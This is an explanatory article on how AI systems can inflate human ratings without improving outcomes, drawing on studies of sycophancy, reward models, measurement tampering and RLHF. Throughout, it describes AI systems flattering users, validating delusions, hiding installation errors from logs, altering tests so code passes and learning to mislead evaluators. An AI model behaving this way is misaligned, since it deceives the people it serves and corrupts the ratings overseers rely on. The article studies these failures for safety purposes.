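# How AI systems can manipulate the people who report on their results

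## Human reports as measurements of an AI system's results

Developers of AI systems, and the businesses that buy them, often judge a system's work by reports from the people it served, such as a thumbs-up under an answer, a star rating, or a reply to a survey. The outcome is what the work actually did for those people, and the report is only evidence of it. The people who give reports (reporters) act as measuring instruments, but unusual ones, because the system being measured talks to them. It can get better reports by doing better work, or by influencing the reporters while the outcome stays the same.

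Some companies that sell AI customer support agents now base their charges on customers' reports. Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves. According to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the customer writes something like "that helped" or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom therefore also charges for a frustrated customer who leaves in silence, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands her to a human. It reverses the charge if she later returns to the same conversation for help. CX Foundation (2026) reports that other sellers use different rules, with Salesforce charging $2.00 when the customer confirms that the case was resolved, and Crescendo charging when the ticket closes and the customer's satisfaction rose during the conversation.

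People rely on such signals largely because of cost. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, compared a new support agent at the company T-Tech with an older scripted bot. They could count how many of the new agent's 17,745 conversations closed without a human operator, which is an implicit kind of customer report. But professional assessors checked only 722 conversation segments for critical errors.

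Some outcomes are also visible only to the customer. In TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*, the analyst Craig Durr points out that the only person who knows whether the problem went away has already left, so sellers rely on indirect signs, such as the customer not replying or not contacting them again. These signs don't distinguish a customer who gave up from a satisfied one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a more principled argument for asking users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta. They argue that hired annotators who follow a developer's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product.

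### How reports shape a system

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning. The developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses according to a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Over many prompts, the model shifts toward the kinds of responses that score well. Some signals concern correctness or safety, and others come directly from users. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

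Users react to only a few of the responses they see, but training needs scores for many responses that no user has seen. A reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how people would rate a response, supplies these scores. Han and colleagues built one from the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message, which about 0.1% of messages receive. They trained a classifier on a million examples, over-representing messages with hearts so that they made up a tenth of the set, to estimate the probability of a heart from the conversation so far and the response. They then had the chatbot produce four responses to a prompt and updated it toward the one the classifier scored highest, while also using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In the version that gave hearts the most weight, the heart rate in a live test rose by 28% over a version trained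 without them, while the score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%.

Developers also use reports to decide which version of a system to release. In an A/B test, a developer gives a new version to one random group of users and the current version to another, then compares their responses. OpenAI ran such a test on its April update. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Within days it withdrew the update for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests. Developers can also use a reward model to screen versions before a live test. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the rates of heart reactions predicted by Han and colleagues' classifier closely tracked the changes in live tests (a correlation of 0.95).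 They recommend using the classifier, together with other checks, to block releases that would lower the rate. A developer who repeatedly keeps the better-rated of two versions accumulates whatever behaviour earns good ratings, even if no ratings are used in training. This selection affects a system much as training does, but more slowly.

Live tests can catch a version whose training has exploited errors in the reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of Meta's social chatbots through fifteen versions, with seven-day A/B tests of how much people used them. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but use per active user fell by 2.9%. Training had exploited errors in the reward model that real users did not share. Live tests are less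 likely to catch a version that has become better at influencing people, because the users in the test are similar to the people whose ratings shaped it, and it will influence them too.

### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses "measurement tampering" for cases in which an AI system interferes with several measurements at once, so that the results look good although the system has not done what its developers wanted. One of the paper's examples is a model that writes code. Its developers cannot check directly that a program always behaves as they intend, so they reward the model when the program passes a set of tests. The model may then alter the tests so that they pass, and leave the program broken.

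The paper, which is mostly about detecting measurement tampering, relates it to reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, a system behaves badly but still scores well under the reward as the developers wrote it. In reward tampering, the training algorithm receives a high reward even though the reward as written would be low. Measurement tampering can be either, depending on how precisely the developers specified the reward. Suppose an agent flatters customers into giving satisfied replies to a survey. If the written reward is a point for each satisfied reply, the agent is gaming the reward. If the written reward is a point for each solved problem, and the survey is only how the developer finds out whether problems were solved, the agent is tampering with the reward's input.

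Roger and colleagues wrote about measurements in general, but in one of their datasets the measuring instrument is a person. The dataset consists of machine-written stories in which an AI with a profit target makes plans, and in some of them it plans to deceive the auditor who will check the accounts. Their definition of measurement tampering has to be loosened in two ways to cover customers. They reserve the term for cases with several measurements, robust enough that they could not all fail together by chance, so that tampering with them takes some "intention". A support agent often faces a single survey question, and it can be ingratiating without any plan. Manipulation of a reporter is a broader notion that covers any influence that raises the report by means other than a better outcome or a more accurate view of the outcome, whether or not the influence is intended.

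An AI system can manipulate surveys in many ways. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a paper on reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the score is meant to measure), lists priming survey participants with positive framing before they answer as one example of a shortcut. Another is closing support tickets without fixing anything and letting the issues come back as new tickets. These examples illustrate how a system might reason and are not observed cases.

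### A simple model of the reporter

A single report can be split into three parts:

report = outcome as perceived + influence + noise

The outcome as perceived is how this reporter would judge the result if the system did nothing to sway her. Influence is what the system's conduct toward her adds to that judgement. Noise is everything else that affects her report, such as her mood, a slip of the finger, or her own idea of what four stars means. Influence varies between reporters. A compliment that raises one customer's rating by a full star may have no effect on another customer, or may irritate him.

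Developers can reduce random error in human reports by asking more people, because random errors tend to cancel in an average and what remains shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of reporters. Averaging does not remove the AI system's influence on the reporters, at least when that influence pushes mostly in one direction. Ten thousand reports give a precise estimate of the perceived outcome plus the average influence, and ten thousand more will not separate the two.

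A steady influence on reports doesn't distort a comparison between versions of a system. If two versions flatter their customers equally, the flattery raises both average ratings by the same amount, and the better version still scores higher. The comparison fails when one version influences reports more than the other, which training on reports can cause.

An invented example shows how far report and outcome can then drift apart. Suppose a system has ten hours to spend on behalf of a customer. An hour on the job raises both the outcome and the customer's report by 0.05. An hour on pleasing the customer leaves the outcome alone and raises the report by 0.08. If the system puts *h* hours into the job and the remainder into pleasing, then

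gain in outcome = 0.05*h*

gain in report = 0.05*h* + 0.08(10 − *h*) = 0.8 − 0.03*h*

Ten hours of honest work give +0.5 for both the customer's benefit and the survey score. Each hour moved from the job to pleasing the customer lowers the benefit by 0.05 and raises the survey score by 0.03. The survey score is therefore highest, at +0.8, when *h* is zero and the customer has gained nothing. A developer who compares the two approaches by survey alone will prefer the system that spent no time on the job.

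The all-or-nothing result comes from the example's assumption that each extra hour adds the same amount. Real flattery presumably becomes less effective with repetition, and a customer whose problem persists will often notice. Suppose instead that only the first four hours of pleasing are worth 0.08 each and any further hour is worth less than 0.05. The survey score is now highest, at +0.62, with six hours of work and four of pleasing, and the outcome is +0.3. This system is probably a more realistic worry, because it does a passable job and still scores higher on the survey than honest work would, while leaving the customer worse off.

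A similar but minor real case occurred early in the training of *Doctor-R1* (2025), a model that questions and advises patients. When talking to simulated patients, the model sometimes repeated empathetic statements to raise its empathy score while conveying little information. Researchers noticed this while reviewing about 50 high-scoring conversations a day. The reward also weighted medical accuracy heavily, which limited how much the model could gain from empathy alone.

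### What does not count as manipulation

Ratings can rise because the work got better. At T-Tech, the share of conversations closed without a human operator went from 63.3% with the old bot to 80.8% with the new agent. An agent that was good at making customers give up could produce the same increase, and Stoianov and colleagues note that closure does not necessarily mean resolution. But they also found that repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, and assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the interactions they reviewed, against 25.9% for the old bot. Real improvement is therefore the more likely explanation. An honest explanation from the agent can also raise a rating without manipulation. If a customer underrates a good repair and the agent truthfully tells her what it fixed, her higher rating is more accurate.

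Reporters also make honest mistakes. Han and colleagues found that the messages that had received hearts included factual answers that users perceived as correct, and their reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. A user who rewards a false answer because she cannot check it has misread the outcome, though the system did nothing to cause the mistake. However, such mistakes may not be harmless noise.

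When training favours the kinds of error that users fail to notice, and the system makes more of them because users rate them well, the users' rating mistakes depend on the system's behaviour. The extra approval gained this way counts as manipulation.

Some people lie in their reports for reasons of their own. A customer may leave one star hoping for a refund, or five stars to get the survey over with. These reports mislead the developer, but they don't result from manipulation, because any other system would have received them too. When an agent offers a discount in return for five stars, the insincere reports it collects do result from manipulation, because its offer produced them.

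### Why no intention is needed

A system can learn to manipulate reporters without anything like a wish to deceive them. Han and colleagues' chatbot, for example, said goodbye more often when it was trained to earn hearts from users. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In the version trained with the most weight on hearts, 2.8% of responses contained "bye", against 0.72% in the version trained without hearts. It sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Nobody at Meta wanted this, and the model need not have planned it. Some responses happened to include a farewell, those responses scored better, and training made them more common.

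Training reinforces whatever scored well, so flattery or misleading claims can become common by the same process unless the developer's other signals prevent it. The scoring rule can look harmless. Intercom's billing rule counts silence after an answer as a resolution, but not silence after a clarifying question. Sher is describing pricing, not training, but a developer who trained a support agent on that count would favour answers over questions, even when the agent should ask.

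An AI system has four main ways to get better reports without producing better outcomes. It can please the reporter, so that she rates poor work highly because the conversation was agreeable. It can mislead her about the work, so that she rates a result she did not get. It can manipulate only the people who are easiest to sway and behave well with everyone else. It can also influence who reports and when, for instance by asking a customer for a rating right after a repair, while she is still grateful and cannot yet know whether the repair will hold.

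## Winning good ratings by pleasing the user

Suppose a user asks an AI system whether she was wrong to skip her sister's wedding. The system could suggest that she apologise, or it could assure her that she put her own wellbeing first and owes nobody an explanation. The second reply makes her feel better about herself, so she gives it a thumbs-up, and the developer's training then makes similar replies more common. The developer can't tell from her rating whether she liked the advice or liked hearing that she was right, and training rewards both in the same way.

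A system can raise its ratings this way without making false claims about its work. But this can fail if the user sees through the flattery, or if the developer's other training signals outweigh her thumbs-up. How well pleasing people works is therefore an empirical question.

### How people rate replies that agree with them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on disputes between people. The first used four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Each of 804 participants imagined being one of the posters and read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a reply in the same style that gave the forum's verdict. In the second experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict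 from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

Participants rated the agreeable replies higher than the critical ones, and the agreeable replies left them more sure of themselves and less willing to make amends. The table shows each difference as a percentage of the average for the critical replies.

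| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −28% | −10% |

The agreeable version is rated about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. That gain is modest, but a developer who compared the two versions on a few thousand ratings would easily detect it and pick the agreeable one.

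The second experiment compared a chatbot that agreed with users to one that condemned them, with no neutral version, so the result may reflect people's dislike of condemnation as much as their enjoyment of agreement. The first experiment is fairer because its critical reply gave a verdict that a crowd of people had reached independently, but that reply was also blunt. Neither experiment tested a tactful reply that suggested an apology without saying the user was at fault, which might have received ratings much closer to those of the agreeable reply.

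Participants do not seem to have noticed that the chatbot was flattering them. In their written comments, they called the agreeable version "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one. Raters could discount flattery if they recognised it, but these participants took the agreement as an honest assessment and rated it accordingly. The tone of the replies had less effect. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote them in the voice of a close friend, participants saw the AI differently, but their views of the dispute stayed the same.

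Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version under the same title in *Science* in March 2026, covering three experiments with 2,405 participants. They reported that even a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility.

Widely used models already agree with people a great deal. Cheng and colleagues gave eleven of them 2,000 posts from a forum that had judged the poster to be at fault, and asked for a one-word verdict on each. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. Random verdicts would have cleared about half, so this figure alone doesn't show whether the models were biased toward the user or simply unable to judge. Their broader comparison is stronger evidence of bias, because across requests for advice and descriptions of questionable conduct, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than humans did, according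 to the *Science* version. This is what one would expect if developers had trained the models on ratings that reward agreement, but it doesn't show that the ratings were the cause.

### From a mild preference to a constant habit

Training can turn a mild taste for agreement into near-constant agreement, and a little arithmetic shows why. Developers often collect comparisons, in which a person sees two replies and picks the better one. A reward model then learns a score for each reply, usually with a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

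probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. Suppose people prefer a flattering reply to an otherwise identical plain reply in three out of four comparisons. The formula then fits best when the flattering reply scores ln 3 (about 1.1) higher. The formula doesn't represent why people chose a reply, so the reward model would learn the same gap if they had picked those replies for their accuracy.

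The developer next trains the chatbot to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as:

objective = average score − *β* × drift from the starting model

The model that does best on this objective multiplies the starting model's odds of giving a flattering reply rather than a plain one by *e*^(gap/*β*). With a gap of ln 3 and *β* at 0.1, that factor is 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000. If the starting model flattered in one reply out of ten, the best model would give more than 6,000 flattering replies for each plain one. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, and other signals may discourage flattery. But the calculation explains why a model trained on a 75% preference for flattery flatters more than 75% of the time and gives flattery even to the quarter of users who preferred the plain reply.

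People's choices can reinforce a habit even if they don't like it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with the needless use of the word "AI". They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on accurate, safe replies that mentioned "AI" in nearly every sentence, and on replies that told users to do harmful things without a warning and did not mention "AI". The resulting model used the word in about 42% of its replies to prompts containing "can you".

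Hahm and colleagues then put this model through an ordinary training process. It wrote four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, another model (GPT-4.1) ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst replies to each prompt formed a pair. Only the better reply contained "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, compared with 0.12% where only the worse reply did. When GPT-4.1 compared two replies with similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the reply with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of replies containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

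To check whether people would have made the same choices, Hahm and colleagues asked 20 participants to pick the best and worst replies to a total of 1,000 prompts. In 36.1% of the resulting pairs, only the best reply contained "AI", while in 1.3% only the worst did. People choosing by quality would therefore have produced nearly the same skewed data.

The contrast between good and bad replies was extreme, so Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with replies that differed only slightly in quality. Instead of reinforcement learning, they used a milder method in which the model writes several replies and the reward model selects one. As the number of replies to choose from increased from one to sixteen, the share of selected replies containing "AI" still rose from 11% to 33%. The share did not rise when they removed the quality difference. The effect also occurred without the trigger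 phrase. When a model tied the word to good replies on every prompt, the same selection method raised the share from 45% to 97%.

The same thing happened with nine other habits, including praise for Nike or Tesla, claims that one sex is superior, and requests for more resources. Flattery was not one of them, but it would probably spread more easily, because many raters like the flattery itself as well as the good work that may come with it. If a support agent's most competent replies were also its most fawning, it would become more fawning even if every customer found that tiresome.

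A better reward model does not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models from other developers, all of which preferred replies without the word "AI" when the content was similar. Selection by these models still favoured replies with "AI", because those replies really were better. They also tried three reward models designed by other researchers to resist this sort of error. Two of them held the share of replies with "AI" to 59% and 67% at most, but quality then improved much less, and the trained model beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With the third, it won more than 90% of comparisons, but every reply came to contain "AI".

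The habit can also pass from one model to another. Hahm and colleagues used reward models based on the skewed comparisons to train two other small models, which had no such link between the word and quality. Both learned to use "AI" more often, with the share rising from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. A developer who reuses old comparison data could pass a habit on to a new model in this way.

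All of this depends on a link between habit and quality that the researchers deliberately built in. They leave open whether such links arise on their own in ordinary training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which had a very large number of users. By OpenAI's account, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them toward impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also made other changes, including to the model's memory of past conversations and its use of fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

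OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. In some cases OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

An invented example shows how adding a signal can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.10 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.15 higher on thumbs, and the training reward is a weighted average of the two:

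advantage of flattery = −0.10 × (1 − *w*) + 0.15*w* = 0.25*w* − 0.10

Here *w* is the weight on thumbs ratings. Flattery lowers the reward by 0.05 at a weight of 0.2, so training discourages it, but raises the reward by 0.025 at a weight of 0.5, so training encourages it. The effect reverses at 0.4, even though users' tastes stay the same. A developer who raised the weight in small steps would see little sign of trouble before reaching that point. Several changes that each made flattery slightly more rewarding could have the same result, which fits OpenAI's description of changes that looked fine separately.

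The update also passed OpenAI's checks. Results from the company's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

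OpenAI later said it had been wrong to trust the favourable A/B test over the testers' sense that something was off. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because the new training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, the model could be expected to score well on them whether or not it had become more useful. The testers were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. The thumbs-based reward had not trained the model to win their approval, so their doubts were better evidence than their small number suggested.

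The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

How much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data is unknown. OpenAI published its explanation on 2 May, days after the rollback, and called it an early assessment. It did not compare the model with a version trained without the new signal, which would be the direct way to find out. The explanation is good evidence that training with user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a deployed model and that a favourable A/B test can fail to reveal it, but it doesn't show that ratings alone would have been enough to cause the sycophancy.

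### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

Sycophancy may earn good ratings in everyday use too, even where a developer has tried to train it away. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. The researchers used other Claude models to classify each conversation by its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The potential to distort beliefs was severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion. For value judgements, the concern was users leaving moral verdicts to Claude, and for actions, users letting Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages for them.

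Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, concerning beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate cases were more common, and both moderate and severe cases were concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

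Sycophantic validation was the most common way that conversations could distort users' beliefs. In one group of severe cases, users thought that relatives, colleagues or the authorities were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most conversations that could distort beliefs got worse over time, as users built on each confirmation.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions. A developer who trained a model on the raw ratings would therefore encourage such conversations slightly more than others.

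These ratings have several limitations as evidence. Each one applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have been rewarding useful advice rather than the flattery beside it. Nobody knows how the user would have rated a franker reply to the same message, because she never saw one. Rating was also optional, so the users who did it may differ from the rest.

Timing may also have affected the comparison. The overall share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in the first month to more than 83% by the end. Conversations with potential for distortion became more common over the same period, so they fall disproportionately in months when ratings were higher overall. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, but they don't describe a similar check by month. The timing could explain a difference of up to about four percentage points, but only part of a larger one. Even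 if there were no difference, the ratings would not help Anthropic detect conversations it wants to prevent.

The share of thumbs-up fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. This is partly due to the method, because the classifier counted expressions of regret among those signs, and people who regret something are unlikely to praise it. It is more informative that users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations better than average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

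### What a trained preference model rewards

Anthropic does not train Claude on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so those ratings don't show what its training rewards. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons between replies. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers generated 3,600 artificial conversations in which the user's last message invited a distorting reply, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a second Claude model judged which replies supported the distortion. The researchers then had the preference model choose from larger and larger sets of these replies.

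The share of distorting replies among the preference model's choices hardly changed as it had more replies to choose from. The share should have risen if the model favoured distortion, or fallen if it disfavoured it. The preference model therefore favoured such replies less than the thumbs data would suggest, but it gave Claude no consistent incentive to avoid them. On this evidence, any tendency to avoid them has to come from another part of the training.

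The size of the effect is uncertain because the judging was noisy. Sharma and colleagues found pairs of replies that gave identical advice but received different labels, sometimes only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". They also found pairs that received different labels for no apparent reason. If the labels are partly random, a real preference in either direction would look weaker than it is.

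### Whether users simply value support

People may rate supportive replies highly because support is valuable. If someone upset after a quarrel wanted comfort and feels calmer after a chat with an AI, the outcome was good and her high rating is accurate. The AI hasn't manipulated her by the definition used here.

In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, a user with a deadline, a pile of laundry and no lunch by one in the afternoon asks the assistant to decide for him because he can't think straight. One reply tells him firmly to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other also tells him to eat first, but adds that he knows his situation better and asks which option sounds more doable. The study classed the firm reply as supporting disempowerment, and the preference model scored it much higher (0.84 against −0.14). Many people would also prefer the firm reply. Some of the approval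 these conversations received was probably for good service, and Sharma and colleagues allow that their findings could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

Anthropic also stresses that users in these conversations are seldom passive. They ask "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and they usually accept the answer with little resistance. But a person who asks whether she is wrong is asking for a judgement, which is useful to her only if different facts would have led to a different answer. If the system would have taken her side whatever she had done, she learns nothing about her conduct from its agreement, though it may comfort her. Whether her rating is accurate then depends on whether she thought she was getting a judgement or comfort.

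In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants praised the agreeable chatbot for its objectivity, which suggests that they valued its agreement as an assessment and not just as kindness. But in the second experiment the chatbot wasn't objective, because it had been instructed to agree. The extra half-point in their ratings therefore rested at least partly on a false belief that its assessment was objective.

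The experiments give weaker evidence on whether the agreement made anyone worse off. Participants stated what they intended to do, and nobody followed up to see what they did or how their relationships fared. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had found the poster at fault, so a lower willingness to apologise looks like a worse result. In the second experiment, participants brought their own conflicts, which the researchers deliberately limited to ambiguous situations. Some may have been in the right, and a chatbot that talked them out of a needless apology would have helped them. The experiments also did not measure how much comfort the participants felt, or how long it lasted.

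A more direct test would be to tell people, before they rate a chatbot, that it had been instructed to agree with them. If ratings fell, the earlier ones had depended on people mistaking the agreement for sincere; otherwise, people valued the comfort itself. Cheng and colleagues revealed the instructions only after participants had rated the chatbot. They suspect that preferences would shift once people knew about the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere, but they leave this for future work.

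### How developers now treat ratings and sycophancy

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI still described user ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it promised to add sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and to treat problems of behaviour, including personality, as grounds for blocking a release. It said it would do so even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B test looks good, as was the case when OpenAI released the update in April.

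Sharma and colleagues, whose lead author was at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that human feedback still plays a central role in training AI assistants after their initial training on text. Developers now combine it with other material, such as examples that a model generates from a written statement of how it should behave. They can use such a statement to instruct a model not to flatter, which they can't do with a thumbs-up. But Sharma and colleagues point out that most collections of human preferences record what people liked at the time, which may not reflect their long-term interests.

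Anthropic reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined across generations of Claude but has not disappeared. It considers further reduction necessary but not enough, because users would still hand over decisions they might later wish they had made themselves. Its safeguards also work mainly on single exchanges, so they can miss a pattern that builds up over dozens of messages that each look harmless alone.

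## Persuading the user that the work went well

A user may also rate a bad result highly because she believes it is good. She is sincerely reporting what she thinks the system achieved, not rewarding flattery.

Sometimes the user can't see what the system did, as when an agent changes settings on a server and she reads only its final message. Other times she can see all the work but lacks the time or skill to judge it, as with a long program. Researchers have studied the first case mostly with mathematics and the second mostly with experiments on people.

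### When the user cannot see what the system did

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when developers train a system on ratings from people who see only part of its work. In their model, the system observes everything relevant, while the user sees only traces, such as a log file. Different courses of events can leave the same traces. The user has some belief about how likely each one is, and she values the work at the average:

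apparent value = sum over possible explanations of (probability she gives the explanation × its true value to her)

When she compares two pieces of work, she tends to prefer the one with the higher apparent value. A reward model fitted to her choices therefore learns apparent value, and training against that reward model teaches the system to raise it. The gap between apparent and true value is her error, so over many tasks

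average apparent value = average true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If training produces a system that looks better than the best possible system but is worse, then by this equation users must overestimate it more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call a larger overestimate "deceptive inflation" when the system's apparent value is also higher. They call a smaller underestimate "overjustification" when the system's true value is also lower, because the system gives up real value to show the user what it did. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

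In the paper's main example, an agent has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on the card. The user reads the log afterwards. The agent can add an instruction to its command to discard error messages, so that a failed CUDA installation leaves nothing in the log. The user values the drivers at 1 and a working CUDA at another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. If the log shows that the drivers were installed but contains nothing about CUDA, she thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried to install it.

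| What happened after the drivers were in place | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Agent did not try CUDA | 1 | −2 |

The last two rows leave the same log, so the user values both at −2, the average of −5 and 1. Hiding a failure therefore looks better to her than reporting it, which she values at −4, although hiding it is worse for her. If half of all attempts succeed, an agent that shows its errors has an average value of 3.5, both true and apparent. An agent that hides them has a true average of 3 and an apparent average of 4.5. When Lang and colleagues trained a small agent on the choices of a simulated user with these numbers, it learned to hide its errors.

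A more suspicious user would remove the agent's incentive to hide failures. If she thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability *q*, she values the log at 1 − 6*q*. The agent gains from hiding a failure only if that value is above −4, so only if *q* is below five sixths. She would be suspicious enough if she knew the agent well, because an agent that always tries CUDA and always hides its failures leaves a silent log only when it has failed. But a customer who deals with a support agent twice a year has little chance to learn its habits.

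A user's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the drivers, which has a true value of 1. A user who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values that decision at −4.4. If the agent tries CUDA anyway and shows its errors, the true value is −2.5, and she values it correctly. Training therefore favours trying CUDA, even though the attempt will probably fail and serves only to show her that the agent isn't hiding anything.

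Too much trust causes a different problem. In another of the paper's examples, an installation program prints nothing when it succeeds. When the simulated user was 90% confident that silence meant success, the agent learned to skip the installation. When she was only 10% confident, it learned to print a long log that she did not want.

Lang and colleagues also gave the training algorithm an exact description of what the simulated user believed when she saw each log. The agent then learned the best behaviour in three of four test cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. It still hid errors in the main example. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so the algorithm can't learn from the user's choices how much she prefers one case to the other. No developer has an exact description of real users' beliefs.

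The examples are very small, and the users in them are mathematical models. The theory also assumes that what the user observes depends only on what happened. In practice, it can also depend on what the system tells her, which probably makes the problem worse. A customer often has little else to go on. An assistant can tell her that a failed booking went through, or that a product has a feature it lacks, and she may have no log to check the message against.

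### When the user sees the work but cannot judge it

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model answers a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In APPS, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

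The QuALITY experiments used two rewards. One came from a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on this kind of answer and argument, and the other from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements for APPS to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. In effect, this trained the model to pass the checks that people make. The reward matched people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) nearly as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

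They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per item and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

The false positive rate here is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators considered more likely right than wrong. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

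| | QuALITY, specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

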